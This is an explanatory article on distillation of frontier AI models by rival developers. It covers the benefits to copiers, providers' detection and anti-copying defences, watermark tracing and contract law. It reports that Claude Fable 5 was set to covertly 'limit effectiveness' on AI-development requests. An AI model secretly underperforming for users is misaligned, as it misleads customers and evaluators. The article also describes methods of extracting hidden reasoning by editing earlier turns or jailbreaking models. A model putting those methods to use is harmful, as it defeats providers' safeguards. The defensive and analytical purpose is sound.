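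Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for its distilled students came to about 4 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. Lambert concluded that the traffic from Moonshot and MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training (all training after pre-training), but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely affect its next model.

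His verdict on DeepSeek was reasonable in February. *s1* got a large improvement from only 1,000 traces, but DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so there was less latent ability for a few traces to activate. However, Anthropic's September report attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February count. Even at 2,000 tokens each, that is 24 billion tokens, more than the whole Olmo 3 set.

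### Why a little data can go a long way

A teacher's traces mainly prepare the student for reinforcement learning, in which the student learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per problem, a student that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts will solve only 1.6% of the problems at least once. If fine-tuning on some traces raises its success rate to 5%, that share rises to 56%, and reinforcement learning can produce the rest of the improvement.

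In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) calls this a "cold start" and argues that it is helpful but not essential. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models. A developer without a teacher model can have its own model attempt each problem many times, then fine-tune it on the correct solutions. Beren says this works but uses computing power somewhat inefficiently.

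The inefficiency can be large. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts for each correct solution. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, it would have to generate 400 billion tokens to collect 800,000 correct solutions. Buying that many from a teacher would take 4 billion tokens, and the output would cost about $80,000. The actual difference would be smaller, because the student improves between rounds and the teacher also makes mistakes. Still, this supports Lambert's description of distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, which Chinese companies find hard to get.

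DeepSeek showed with R1 that a model can learn to reason without being given reasoning traces to start from, though its pre-training data contained some answers from OpenAI models. Beren has a similar doubt about the claim that a recent Microsoft model learned to reason from scratch, because reasoning traces are now all over the web.

People can also write the starter data. Beren points out that American companies pay suppliers such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts' worked solutions, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. He suspects Chinese developers prefer to copy models because it is far cheaper and almost as good. If he is right, ending the copying would raise their costs and slow them for a while, but they could use experts instead.

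### How much computing power it saves

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage several-fold but doesn't eliminate it.

Epoch admits that the evidence for this guess is patchy. On science questions, DeepSeek's distilled students matched models with several times more pre-training compute, and on mathematics they matched models with orders of magnitude more. Such gains on single benchmarks may not carry over to general ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation saved. Epoch also cites OpenAI's small models, such as GPT-5 mini. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5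 mini only about 56% of the time, though the small model was probably several times smaller.

A saving of "several times" is consistent with both sides of the dispute. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, a common approximation, a threefold saving makes up $\log 3/\log 10$, or 48%, of the capability gap from a tenfold difference in computing power. A fivefold saving makes up 70%. Distillation could then be the largest single reason why a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stays close to them. But Epoch's examples mostly involve small students of much larger teachers, and a company that already trains large models well may gain less.

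The saving from distillation also narrows the gap between China and the United States only if it benefits Chinese companies more than American ones. American developers distil their rivals' models too. According to Interconnects, when Elon Musk was asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly".

### The growing role of reinforcement learning

Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is becoming less important. A few years ago, a developer could get close to the best models by fine-tuning on enough of their replies. Now a growing share of the final performance comes from reinforcement learning, which requires the student to generate its own attempts. Published recipes fit this account. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on text and then used reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and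 agent tasks, and Z.ai followed fine-tuning of GLM-5 with three rounds of reinforcement learning, according to a summary by Lambert.

By contrast, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a strong American model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert and Brand reply in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, that grading with the strongest models would be too slow and expensive, and might work no better than a grader the company had built itself. Lambert recalls that a final training run at Thinking Machines, an American start-up, involved 20 to 40 million attempts.

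Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July, some of which Moonshot allegedly used to serve customers. Grading 20 to 40 million attempts once each would use up most or all of that total, so Claude probably didn't grade a full run of that size for Moonshot. The 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have been enough. Smaller runs are also possible, since Hong and colleagues' rubric method needed only about 220,000 grading calls for a pass through its training problems.

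Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation were enough, other developers could easily catch up with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 by training on their outputs, and nobody has. This shows that a copier needs much more than another model's outputs, but Z.ai and Moonshot may still have needed such outputs to get as far as they did.

The podcast includes other explanations for China's progress. Chinese companies have gained access to more chips through smuggling, data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and domestic production. They have far fewer users than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves more of those chips free for training. They have begun to buy more outside data, and their research teams concentrate on one model at a time. An engineer at Moonshot also told Lambert that catching up is cheaper than advancing the frontier. The podcast has no figures for how much any of these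 contributed, so we can't tell from it how they compare with distillation.

Lambert, Brand and Beren all work on models that benefit from free access to other models' outputs, so they have an interest in playing down the threat. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants sanctions on Chinese developers that commit industrial-scale fraud, but he also thinks stopping them would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and calls Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating agents homegrown.

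### Whether Fable 5 could have shaped Kimi K3

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot had little time for the distillation that the White House alleges. Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide on 12 June, three days after releasing it, because of a US export-control order, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot therefore had access for about 18 days before it launched K3 on 16 July.

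Moonshot could have collected the data in fifteen days. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July, about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have made 3.75 million requests in the first half of July. If each reply had 2,000 tokens, it would have collected 7.5 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as in the dataset DeepSeek used to train its student models. But most of the requests Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude went to Opus.

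Using the data in time would have been harder. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces normally comes early in post-training, before the developer generates and filters more data and runs extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes that Fable "likely had no impact" as a teacher on K3 or GLM-5.2, though it could help later models. The campaign against OpenAI peaked after K3's launch, so it doesn't strengthen the case.

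The accusers could answer this in several ways. Lambert says Chinese developers used to release a model within hours or days of finishing its reinforcement learning. K3 may therefore still have been in training in early July, and Moonshot could have added a short round of fine-tuning on Fable's replies at the end. Moonshot also planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after the launch, so it could have trained the published version a little longer than the one on its servers. Or the officials may have used "Fable" loosely for data from several Claude models, and Moonshot could have been collecting some of that data for months.

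A late round of fine-tuning could have improved K3's conversational style or its performance on some kinds of task, but it's much less likely to explain how K3 came close to Fable in general performance. The timing isn't evidence against older Claude models having helped. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to original changes in its architecture.

### What benchmark scores and other traces show

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology and security think tank SCSP, compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. It puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158, a gap of 5 points.

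These movements don't match the alleged campaigns well. The gap shrank most before January 2025, while the US agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". It then widened through much of 2025, when the campaigns were supposedly under way. But earlier copying may have escaped notice, and the gap might have widened further without the campaigns. SCSP cautions that the index can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

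The gap is also hard to measure. Lambert thinks the way Chinese developers approach benchmarks makes their models look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. Brand, who uses K3 for programming at the start-up Prime Intellect, rated its coding at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, behind the best American models of the time.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at developing software exploits. Claude's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so a dataset built from Claude's replies would contain few examples of such work, and a model trained on it could match Claude on ordinary tests but lack this ability. But K3 would have the same weakness if its developer had trained it independently and spent little effort on exploits. The evidence for distillation would be stronger if Chinese companies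 that hadn't copied Claude did better on exploits with similar resources, or if K3 were also weak in most of the other areas Claude refuses to help with.

Some evidence comes from the text that models produce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but Fedasiuk's account of the remark gives no technical details. Some Chinese models have also called themselves Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign that they trained on Claude's output. An August paper described in The Stack's *Stolen valor* suggested that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from American models, and it also implicated GLM-5.2. Such evidence can show that a teacher's text was in a student's training data, but not how much worse the student would have been without it.

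### The delays reported in November 2026

A Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, is the closest thing so far to evidence of what happens when a company loses access to the model it distills from. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had fallen behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another source said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic and OpenAI was getting harder to obtain.

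If these accounts are accurate, both companies benefited enough from distillation that losing some of it slowed them down. But each account rests on one anonymous source, and neither source said how much of the delay the safeguards caused. GLM-5.5 is also four times the size of the 750-billion-parameter model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released three days before the report. That increase in size could cause delays by itself.

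New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, so they probably don't explain why GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule, but they could explain further delays. One person told Reuters that the limits might push GLM-5.5 into early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Z.ai may be less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

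Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the end of distillation would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers such as Moonshot more than large technology companies with their own data. The report fits this prediction but doesn't yet show whether the setback is temporary. Moonshot's switch to other teacher models makes that harder to find out, since its access to American models has changed but not ended.

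### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with several copies of the same pre-trained model. One would train on a frontier teacher's traces, one on traces from an open model, one on solutions written by people, and one on its own correct attempts. All the copies would then get the same reinforcement learning, and the researchers would test them on new problems with checkable answers. They would also measure how much extra computing the other copies needed to catch up with the one taught by the frontier model. This measure would be more informative than a share of the final score because it would show how much computing the frontier teacher had saved.

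Only companies with a lot of computing power could run this experiment at the scale of K3. Brand doubts any of them will publish such a comparison, because it would reveal how they jailbreak their teacher models. Smaller experiments are possible but may not be a reliable guide. Lambert says he doesn't know whether fine-tuning an Olmo model on Claude's real reasoning traces would make the model smarter, since researchers have repeatedly found that the strongest model isn't the best teacher.

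The narrower dispute over Fable and K3 would be easier to resolve. Anthropic could publish how many Fable requests it attributes to Moonshot on each day before 16 July. Moonshot could let an outside examiner test a version of K3 saved at the end of June, with records that prove its date. If that version scored almost as well as the released model, Fable's replies from July can't have contributed much.

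## What providers do to detect and weaken copying

A provider can refuse a copier an account, detect the copier's requests, hide part of the model's output, or change the output so that it is less useful for training another model. If these measures fail, the provider can look for signs that a competitor's model was copied from its own. These measures also affect customers who aren't copying, and most of the published figures on how well they work come from providers.

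### Telling a campaign from a busy customer

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. After sign-up, Anthropic checks customers' traffic for huge volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and subjects that match what is most valuable for training a model. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend comparing each customer's usage with their subscription, and watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage.

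Honest customers do all of these things too. A hospital might run one prompt over 50,000 patient records, and a researcher might send thousands of similar benchmark questions from an account opened that morning. A single prompt is weaker evidence still. Let $C$ mean that an account belongs to a copier, and let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be signs the provider has noticed. If the signs are independent of one another among copiers and among other customers, the odds are

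$$\frac{P(C \mid s_1, s_2, \dots)}{P(\text{not } C \mid s_1, s_2, \dots)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(s_1 \mid C)}{P(s_1 \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(s_2 \mid C)}{P(s_2 \mid \text{not } C)} \times \dots$$

Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a copier, and copiers are 50 times as likely as other customers to send a certain prompt. An account that sends it has only a 0.5% chance of belonging to a copier. If the account also shares a payment card with hundreds of others, and such sharing is 200 times as common among copiers, the chance rises to 50%. A third sign that is 20 times as common among copiers raises it to 95%.

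Real signs are rarely independent, though. If 300 employees of one company use the same internal tool, their accounts may share a payment card, a network address and a prompt template, all for the same innocent reason. A provider that multiplied the three ratios would be far too confident.

The campaign that OpenAI attributes partly to people associated with Moonshot shows why providers look at groups of accounts. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, its users averaged about four requests each over the two busiest days, which means few accounts could have stood out by volume. OpenAI found related accounts through a pattern in their prompts, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts and strengthened its sign-up controls.

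A campaign spread over several providers can also look small to each one. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they already share technical indicators with other companies.

Providers now routinely act against suspected copying. OpenAI acted against between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts each week in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic says it has sometimes banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. These figures don't show how many campaigns went unnoticed or how many banned customers were innocent.

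### Withholding the reasoning

Providers hide or summarise reasoning traces because a student model learns more from them than from answers alone. But a model often needs its earlier reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking* says that the API sends Claude's reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted "thinking blocks". The software returns these blocks with each new message, along with the earlier messages, the list of tools and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

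In autumn 2026, Anthropic began checking that each block comes back with the same conversation that produced it. If anything before the block has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can instead choose to have the block removed, so that Claude answers without seeing it. Anthropic says altering earlier turns is a common technique in distillation campaigns.

The rule applies to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On four of the six models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use that block, which makes it harder for copiers to continue saved conversations after a ban.

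Ordinary developers also change earlier turns. When an agent has worked for hours, its software may replace the oldest messages with a summary to save space, insert a reminder, or swap one tool for another. Anthropic has built replacements for these functions, but developers have to adapt their programs to use them. Removing the blocks keeps an old program running, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens, which the customer pays for.

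OpenAI made similar changes to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that OpenAI's API drops hidden reasoning if someone has edited an earlier message, and that older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and runs classifiers on inputs and outputs.

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier for the same purpose and says its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Even at that rate, many of the blocked requests could be legitimate. If 1,000 of every million requests were attempts to extract reasoning, a classifier that caught them all and wrongly blocked 0.1% of the rest would also block 999 legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment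 protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that legitimate customers can therefore pay for a request that produced no answer.

### How much reasoning still gets out

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

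KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that nobody has independently audited Anthropic's claim to have cut attacks by 90 to 99%, and that the claim covers only Anthropic's own platform. Copiers may have moved to other providers. The figures also exclude any extraction Anthropic didn't detect.

The lower end of the range fits a remark by a researcher at a large Chinese technology company, who told the news site 36Kr that it may now take ten attempts to get the usable data that one used to produce, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026).

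The effect of a reduction this large depends on how many traces the copier needs. A campaign that could once have collected 800,000 traces, the number of samples DeepSeek used for its distilled students, would now collect between 8,000 and 80,000. That is still far more than the 1,000 in the *s1* dataset, but it might be too few for a company that already has a good reasoning model and wants to cover many kinds of task.

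OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's reasoning. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The test pooled results from six attacking models, so it covers more than one style of attack, but OpenAI chose all six. At a 0.9% success rate, 1,000 attempts would still yield about nine traces, so low rates are most useful when the provider also detects the attempts and closes the accounts.

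Neither company has shown how much the new limits weaken a student model. OpenAI did compare students that began from the same pre-trained model. One group learned from the final replies, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that customers can normally see, and another learned from the exact reasoning as well. The second group generally did better on cybersecurity tests. This supports hiding the exact reasoning, but a copier can still train on everything the first group used.

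Hidden reasoning also makes agents harder to supervise. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to see when an agent is going wrong. He concedes that written reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it's often the first sign of trouble and can let someone stop an agent before it does damage. The provider can still monitor the full reasoning, but the customer, who knows what the agent was supposed to do, has to rely on a summary and the agent's actions.

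### Making replies harder to learn from

A provider can also leave the reasoning visible but change its content. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing tokens that the teacher considers likely but that would harm a student trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student the copier will use, so it estimates the harm with a small stand-in called a proxy student. Let $p_\theta$ be the proxy's distribution and $L(\theta)$ its loss on a task the provider wants to protect, such as solving mathematics problems. If the proxy trains on reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with a small learning rate $\alpha$, its weights change by $\alpha\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The loss then changes by about $\alpha\, h(x,y)$, where

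$$h(x,y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If $h$ is positive, training on the reply makes the proxy worse at the task. In the form that Allouah and colleagues derive, the provider replaces the teacher's distribution $q$ with

$$q'(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda h(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. In practice, the method applies this one token at a time.

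Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60%, another 39.99%, and a nonsensical third 0.01%. Training on the first would help the proxy ($h=-1$), and training on either of the others would harm it ($h=1$). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the probabilities become about 36%, 64% and 0.02%. The harmful but plausible token is now the most likely, and the nonsensical one remains very unlikely. A larger $h$ or $\lambda$ could make the nonsensical token likely too.

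Allouah and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the real student. The defence lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87% to 82%, and the accuracy of a student trained on its traces from 57% to 34%. The teacher also took 2.9 times as long to generate replies, because estimating $h$ requires extra computation with the proxy.

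Some of the traces were also useless to human readers. When given a problem about empty aeroplane seats, the defended teacher restated the question and repeated the word "raid" without calculating anything.

Allouah and colleagues devised a cheaper defence called product of experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's:

$$q'(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)^{1-\gamma}\, p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

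The teacher then becomes less likely to choose tokens that it considers much more likely than the proxy does, which in effect makes it answer a little more like a weaker model. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the right one a 90% probability while the proxy gives it 30%. With $\gamma = 0.65$, the setting used for GSM8K, the teacher's probability of choosing the right token falls to about 55%.

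This method needs no gradients, and generation took only 1.6 times as long. Its traces were also easier to follow. It solved the seat problem in four clear steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, rated more of its traces as checkable. A person who scored 30 of the traces on the same five-point scale differed from Claude by 0.4 points on average.

Both defences depend on the proxy. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy without changing the strength of antidistillation sampling, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. Cutting the strength by about half restored it to 82%. A provider that changed its proxy without retuning the defence could make its own model much less accurate.

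In trace rewriting, the teacher reasons normally, and the provider rewrites the finished trace before the customer sees it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues reported in 2026, according to Allouah and colleagues, that this raised the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 91.6% and cut the student's from 57.7% to 8.6%. Those results would be remarkable, since the defence seems to hinder copying without making the teacher less accurate.

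But when Allouah and colleagues examined the published training data, they found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two, and about 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. The method had therefore mostly withheld the reasoning. Student models were learning from little more than final answers, and customers would have had almost no reasoning to check.

### Why a fixed student makes a defence look strong

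In most tests of these defences, the copier gives every reply equal weight in training. A real copier can give more weight to the useful ones. Suppose a defence ruins 60 of every 100 replies and leaves the other 40 as useful as before. A copier that weights them all equally will train mostly on bad replies, while one that can partly tell good from bad will be harmed much less.

*The Distillation Game*, by Allouah and colleagues, treats this as a contest. Let $v(x,y)$ be the value of a reply to a student. The provider chooses a released distribution $q'$ that stays close to the original teacher $q$, and the copier then chooses a training mixture $r$ that stays close to $q'$:

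$$\min_{q'} \; \max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim r}\,[v(x,y)] \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}(q' \,\|\, q) \le \varepsilon, \quad \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, q') \le \rho$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much the provider may degrade its own product, and $\rho$ limits how selective the copier can be. A fixed student has $\rho = 0$, so $r$ must equal $q'$. Raising $\rho$ only adds to the copier's options, so the best value the copier can get against a given defence never falls. A test with a fixed student therefore shows the defence at its strongest.

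The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the teacher, a fixed student, and an adaptive student that gives more weight to valuable examples.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Fixed student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
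| MATH | none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH | antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH | product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the fixed student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only five, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. Few providers would accept a defence that harms paying customers as much as it harms copiers. Product of experts did slightly better, lowering the student's score by seven points and the teacher's by nearly six, but the difference between the two methods is within the experiment's noise. The MATH results showed a similar pattern, though they varied more between runs.

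The copier in this experiment also made no new queries and trained only on the replies it already had, so Allouah and colleagues regard their leakage figures as a lower bound. But they tested one small student on mathematics, where it's easy to measure which examples help. A copier who wanted to improve a model's writing or its behaviour as an agent would find it harder to judge the value of each reply.

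### Altering suspected copiers' replies in secret

The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that copiers benefit less from the data. Altering responses only for suspected accounts greatly reduces the average loss of accuracy for honest customers. If a provider applied antidistillation sampling to everyone, customers would lose about five points of accuracy on problems like those in GSM8K. If it applied the method only to flagged accounts, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of its honest customers, honest customers would lose an average of 0.005 points.

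However, the wrongly flagged customers would bear all of that loss. A drop in accuracy from 87% to 82% means about 40% more wrong answers. A customer who gets subtly worse code has no reason to suspect the provider, and may use the code instead of complaining or switching providers as they could after an error message.

Researchers are especially likely to be mistaken for copiers, because measuring a model involves sending many similar prompts on a narrow subject, much as distillation does. If the provider weakened the answers they received, they would report 82% for a model that scores 87% for everyone else, and their data wouldn't show why. If they were testing for a dangerous ability, they could conclude that the model is safer than it is.

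Anthropic had already tried something similar when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) stated that the model would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user, according to a post by the software developer Simon Willison. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the measure as a safeguard against distillation, though the quoted words also cover people who ask for help with training code and may have no interest in copying Claude.

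Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations, and Anthropic apologised within days for making "the wrong trade-off". It promised to route flagged requests visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and to have the API return a reason for each refusal. The agencies issued their advice three months later.

WinBuzzer notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe than secret ones, because a copier can learn from each refusal what the provider has noticed. Anthropic also accepted that being open might mean refusing more queries, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails*. But the agencies themselves say that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for detecting countermeasures. A well-equipped copier may therefore notice altered replies sooner than an innocent customer would.

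Visible safeguards cause problems for researchers too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how they complicated independent tests of Fable 5. Classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. Testers who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's answers. Through the API, a flagged prompt got no answer unless the tester had set up another model to take over. These testers could at least identify the affected questions and report scores with and without them.

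### Looking for the teacher in a finished model

If a copier gets past the other defences, the provider may still be able to show that a rival's model learned from its own. One way is to put a watermark in the teacher's text. In a common scheme, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each position. The teacher then picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a fraction $g$ of tokens would be green by chance, and $G$ of $T$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

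$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{T\,g(1-g)}}$$

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a weak form of this preference passes to a student trained on the text. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the training with a p-value below 0.00001, even if only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. A model that had never seen the watermarked text would produce a signal this strong less than once in 100,000 tests.

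The tester can detect a faint preference by collecting a lot of text. Suppose a quarter of tokens would be green by chance, and the student picks green ones 26% of the time. No reader could see this in a single reply. Over 34,000 tokens, $z$ reaches about 4.3, a p-value of roughly 0.00001. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, so the tester has to avoid counting the same phrase repeatedly.

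In 2026, Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed antidistillation fingerprinting to make the mark stronger without making the teacher's text worse. Like antidistillation sampling, it uses a proxy student, but it picks the tokens that should leave the most detectable mark in a student instead of the ones that would harm the student.

Other tests don't need a watermark. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from a list of candidates by comparing the models' writing. Shared word sequences were unreliable. Patterns in the order of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, worked better because students tended to copy their teachers' sentence structures.

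A test that always picks the closest match from a list of possible teachers is less suitable for an accusation, because it will name the wrong model if the true teacher isn't on the list. The expected number of false matches also grows with the number of pairs checked. With a 1% false-positive rate, comparing 50 models with ten possible teachers would produce about five wrong accusations even if nobody had copied anything. A watermark test allows a much stricter threshold, because the provider knows what its key would produce by chance.

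Even a convincing match shows only that the teacher's text was in the training data, not who collected it or how. A watermarked reply keeps its mark when someone posts it on the web, so a watermark alone couldn't have refuted DeepSeek's explanation of how OpenAI's text got into its pre-training data. The provider would also need account records, or a separate key for each group of suspicious accounts, so that it could trace the mark in the student to particular replies.

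A negative result is also weak evidence, since the copier may have used too little watermarked text to leave a measurable trace. To judge Scott Bessent's claim about "watermarks" in Chinese models, outside experts would need to know how many tokens the testers examined, how many were green, how many green tokens they expected by chance, and how many models they tested before finding a match.

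## What contracts, law and sanctions cover

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, as Reuters notes in a November 2026 review in The Straits Times. Providers forbid some forms of it by contract. They can also try claims under copyright, trade-secret and computer-access law, but these laws fit distillation poorly. The US government has threatened sanctions, but as of 3 December 2026 there were no reports that it had imposed any for distillation.

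### What the terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of their models to build competitors. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms barred using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's approval. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services".

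These clauses leave room for argument about what "compete" means. OpenAI's business terms expressly allowed customers to train classifiers for their own use, so a bank could use GPT's replies to train a model that sorts complaints. A general chatbot trained on the same replies would presumably breach the terms, even if its developer gave it away. The PDF converter described earlier is a harder case. It probably doesn't compete with GPT, but a large model trained on the documents it produces might, and that model's developer would say it had used no GPT output.

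### Who has agreed to them

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Suppose a reseller opens an account and sells access to a blogger, who posts 10,000 of the model's replies online. A developer who has never had an account then trains a student model on those replies. The provider can sue the reseller if its terms prohibit resale, but it has no contract with the developer.

The LMSYS group was in roughly this position when it trained Vicuna on conversations from ShareGPT. A provider could accuse such a developer of causing someone else to break a contract, but under American law the provider would generally have to show that the developer knew about the contract and intended the breach. Downloading conversations that strangers have already posted is unlikely to meet that standard, though it might be met by paying data vendors for records of other people's conversations, as SenseTime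 allegedly did.

Someone who signs up under a false name has still agreed to the terms. If they signed up on an employer's behalf, the employer is normally bound too, but the provider has to prove who was behind the account.

### Breach of contract

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that courts would enforce these restrictions. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they observed that developers had suspended accounts for breaches but hadn't sued for damages or an injunction.

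Federal copyright law can block a provider's contract claim, because it overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In May 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, dismissed a contract claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts from the site. X didn't own its users' posts, and he ruled that it couldn't use its terms to control who copied them. AI providers are in a similar position, because their terms usually give customers whatever rights the provider has in the output. But the output isn't public, and customers receive it only after promising how they will use it. Courts also disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract, so a provider might do better than X did.

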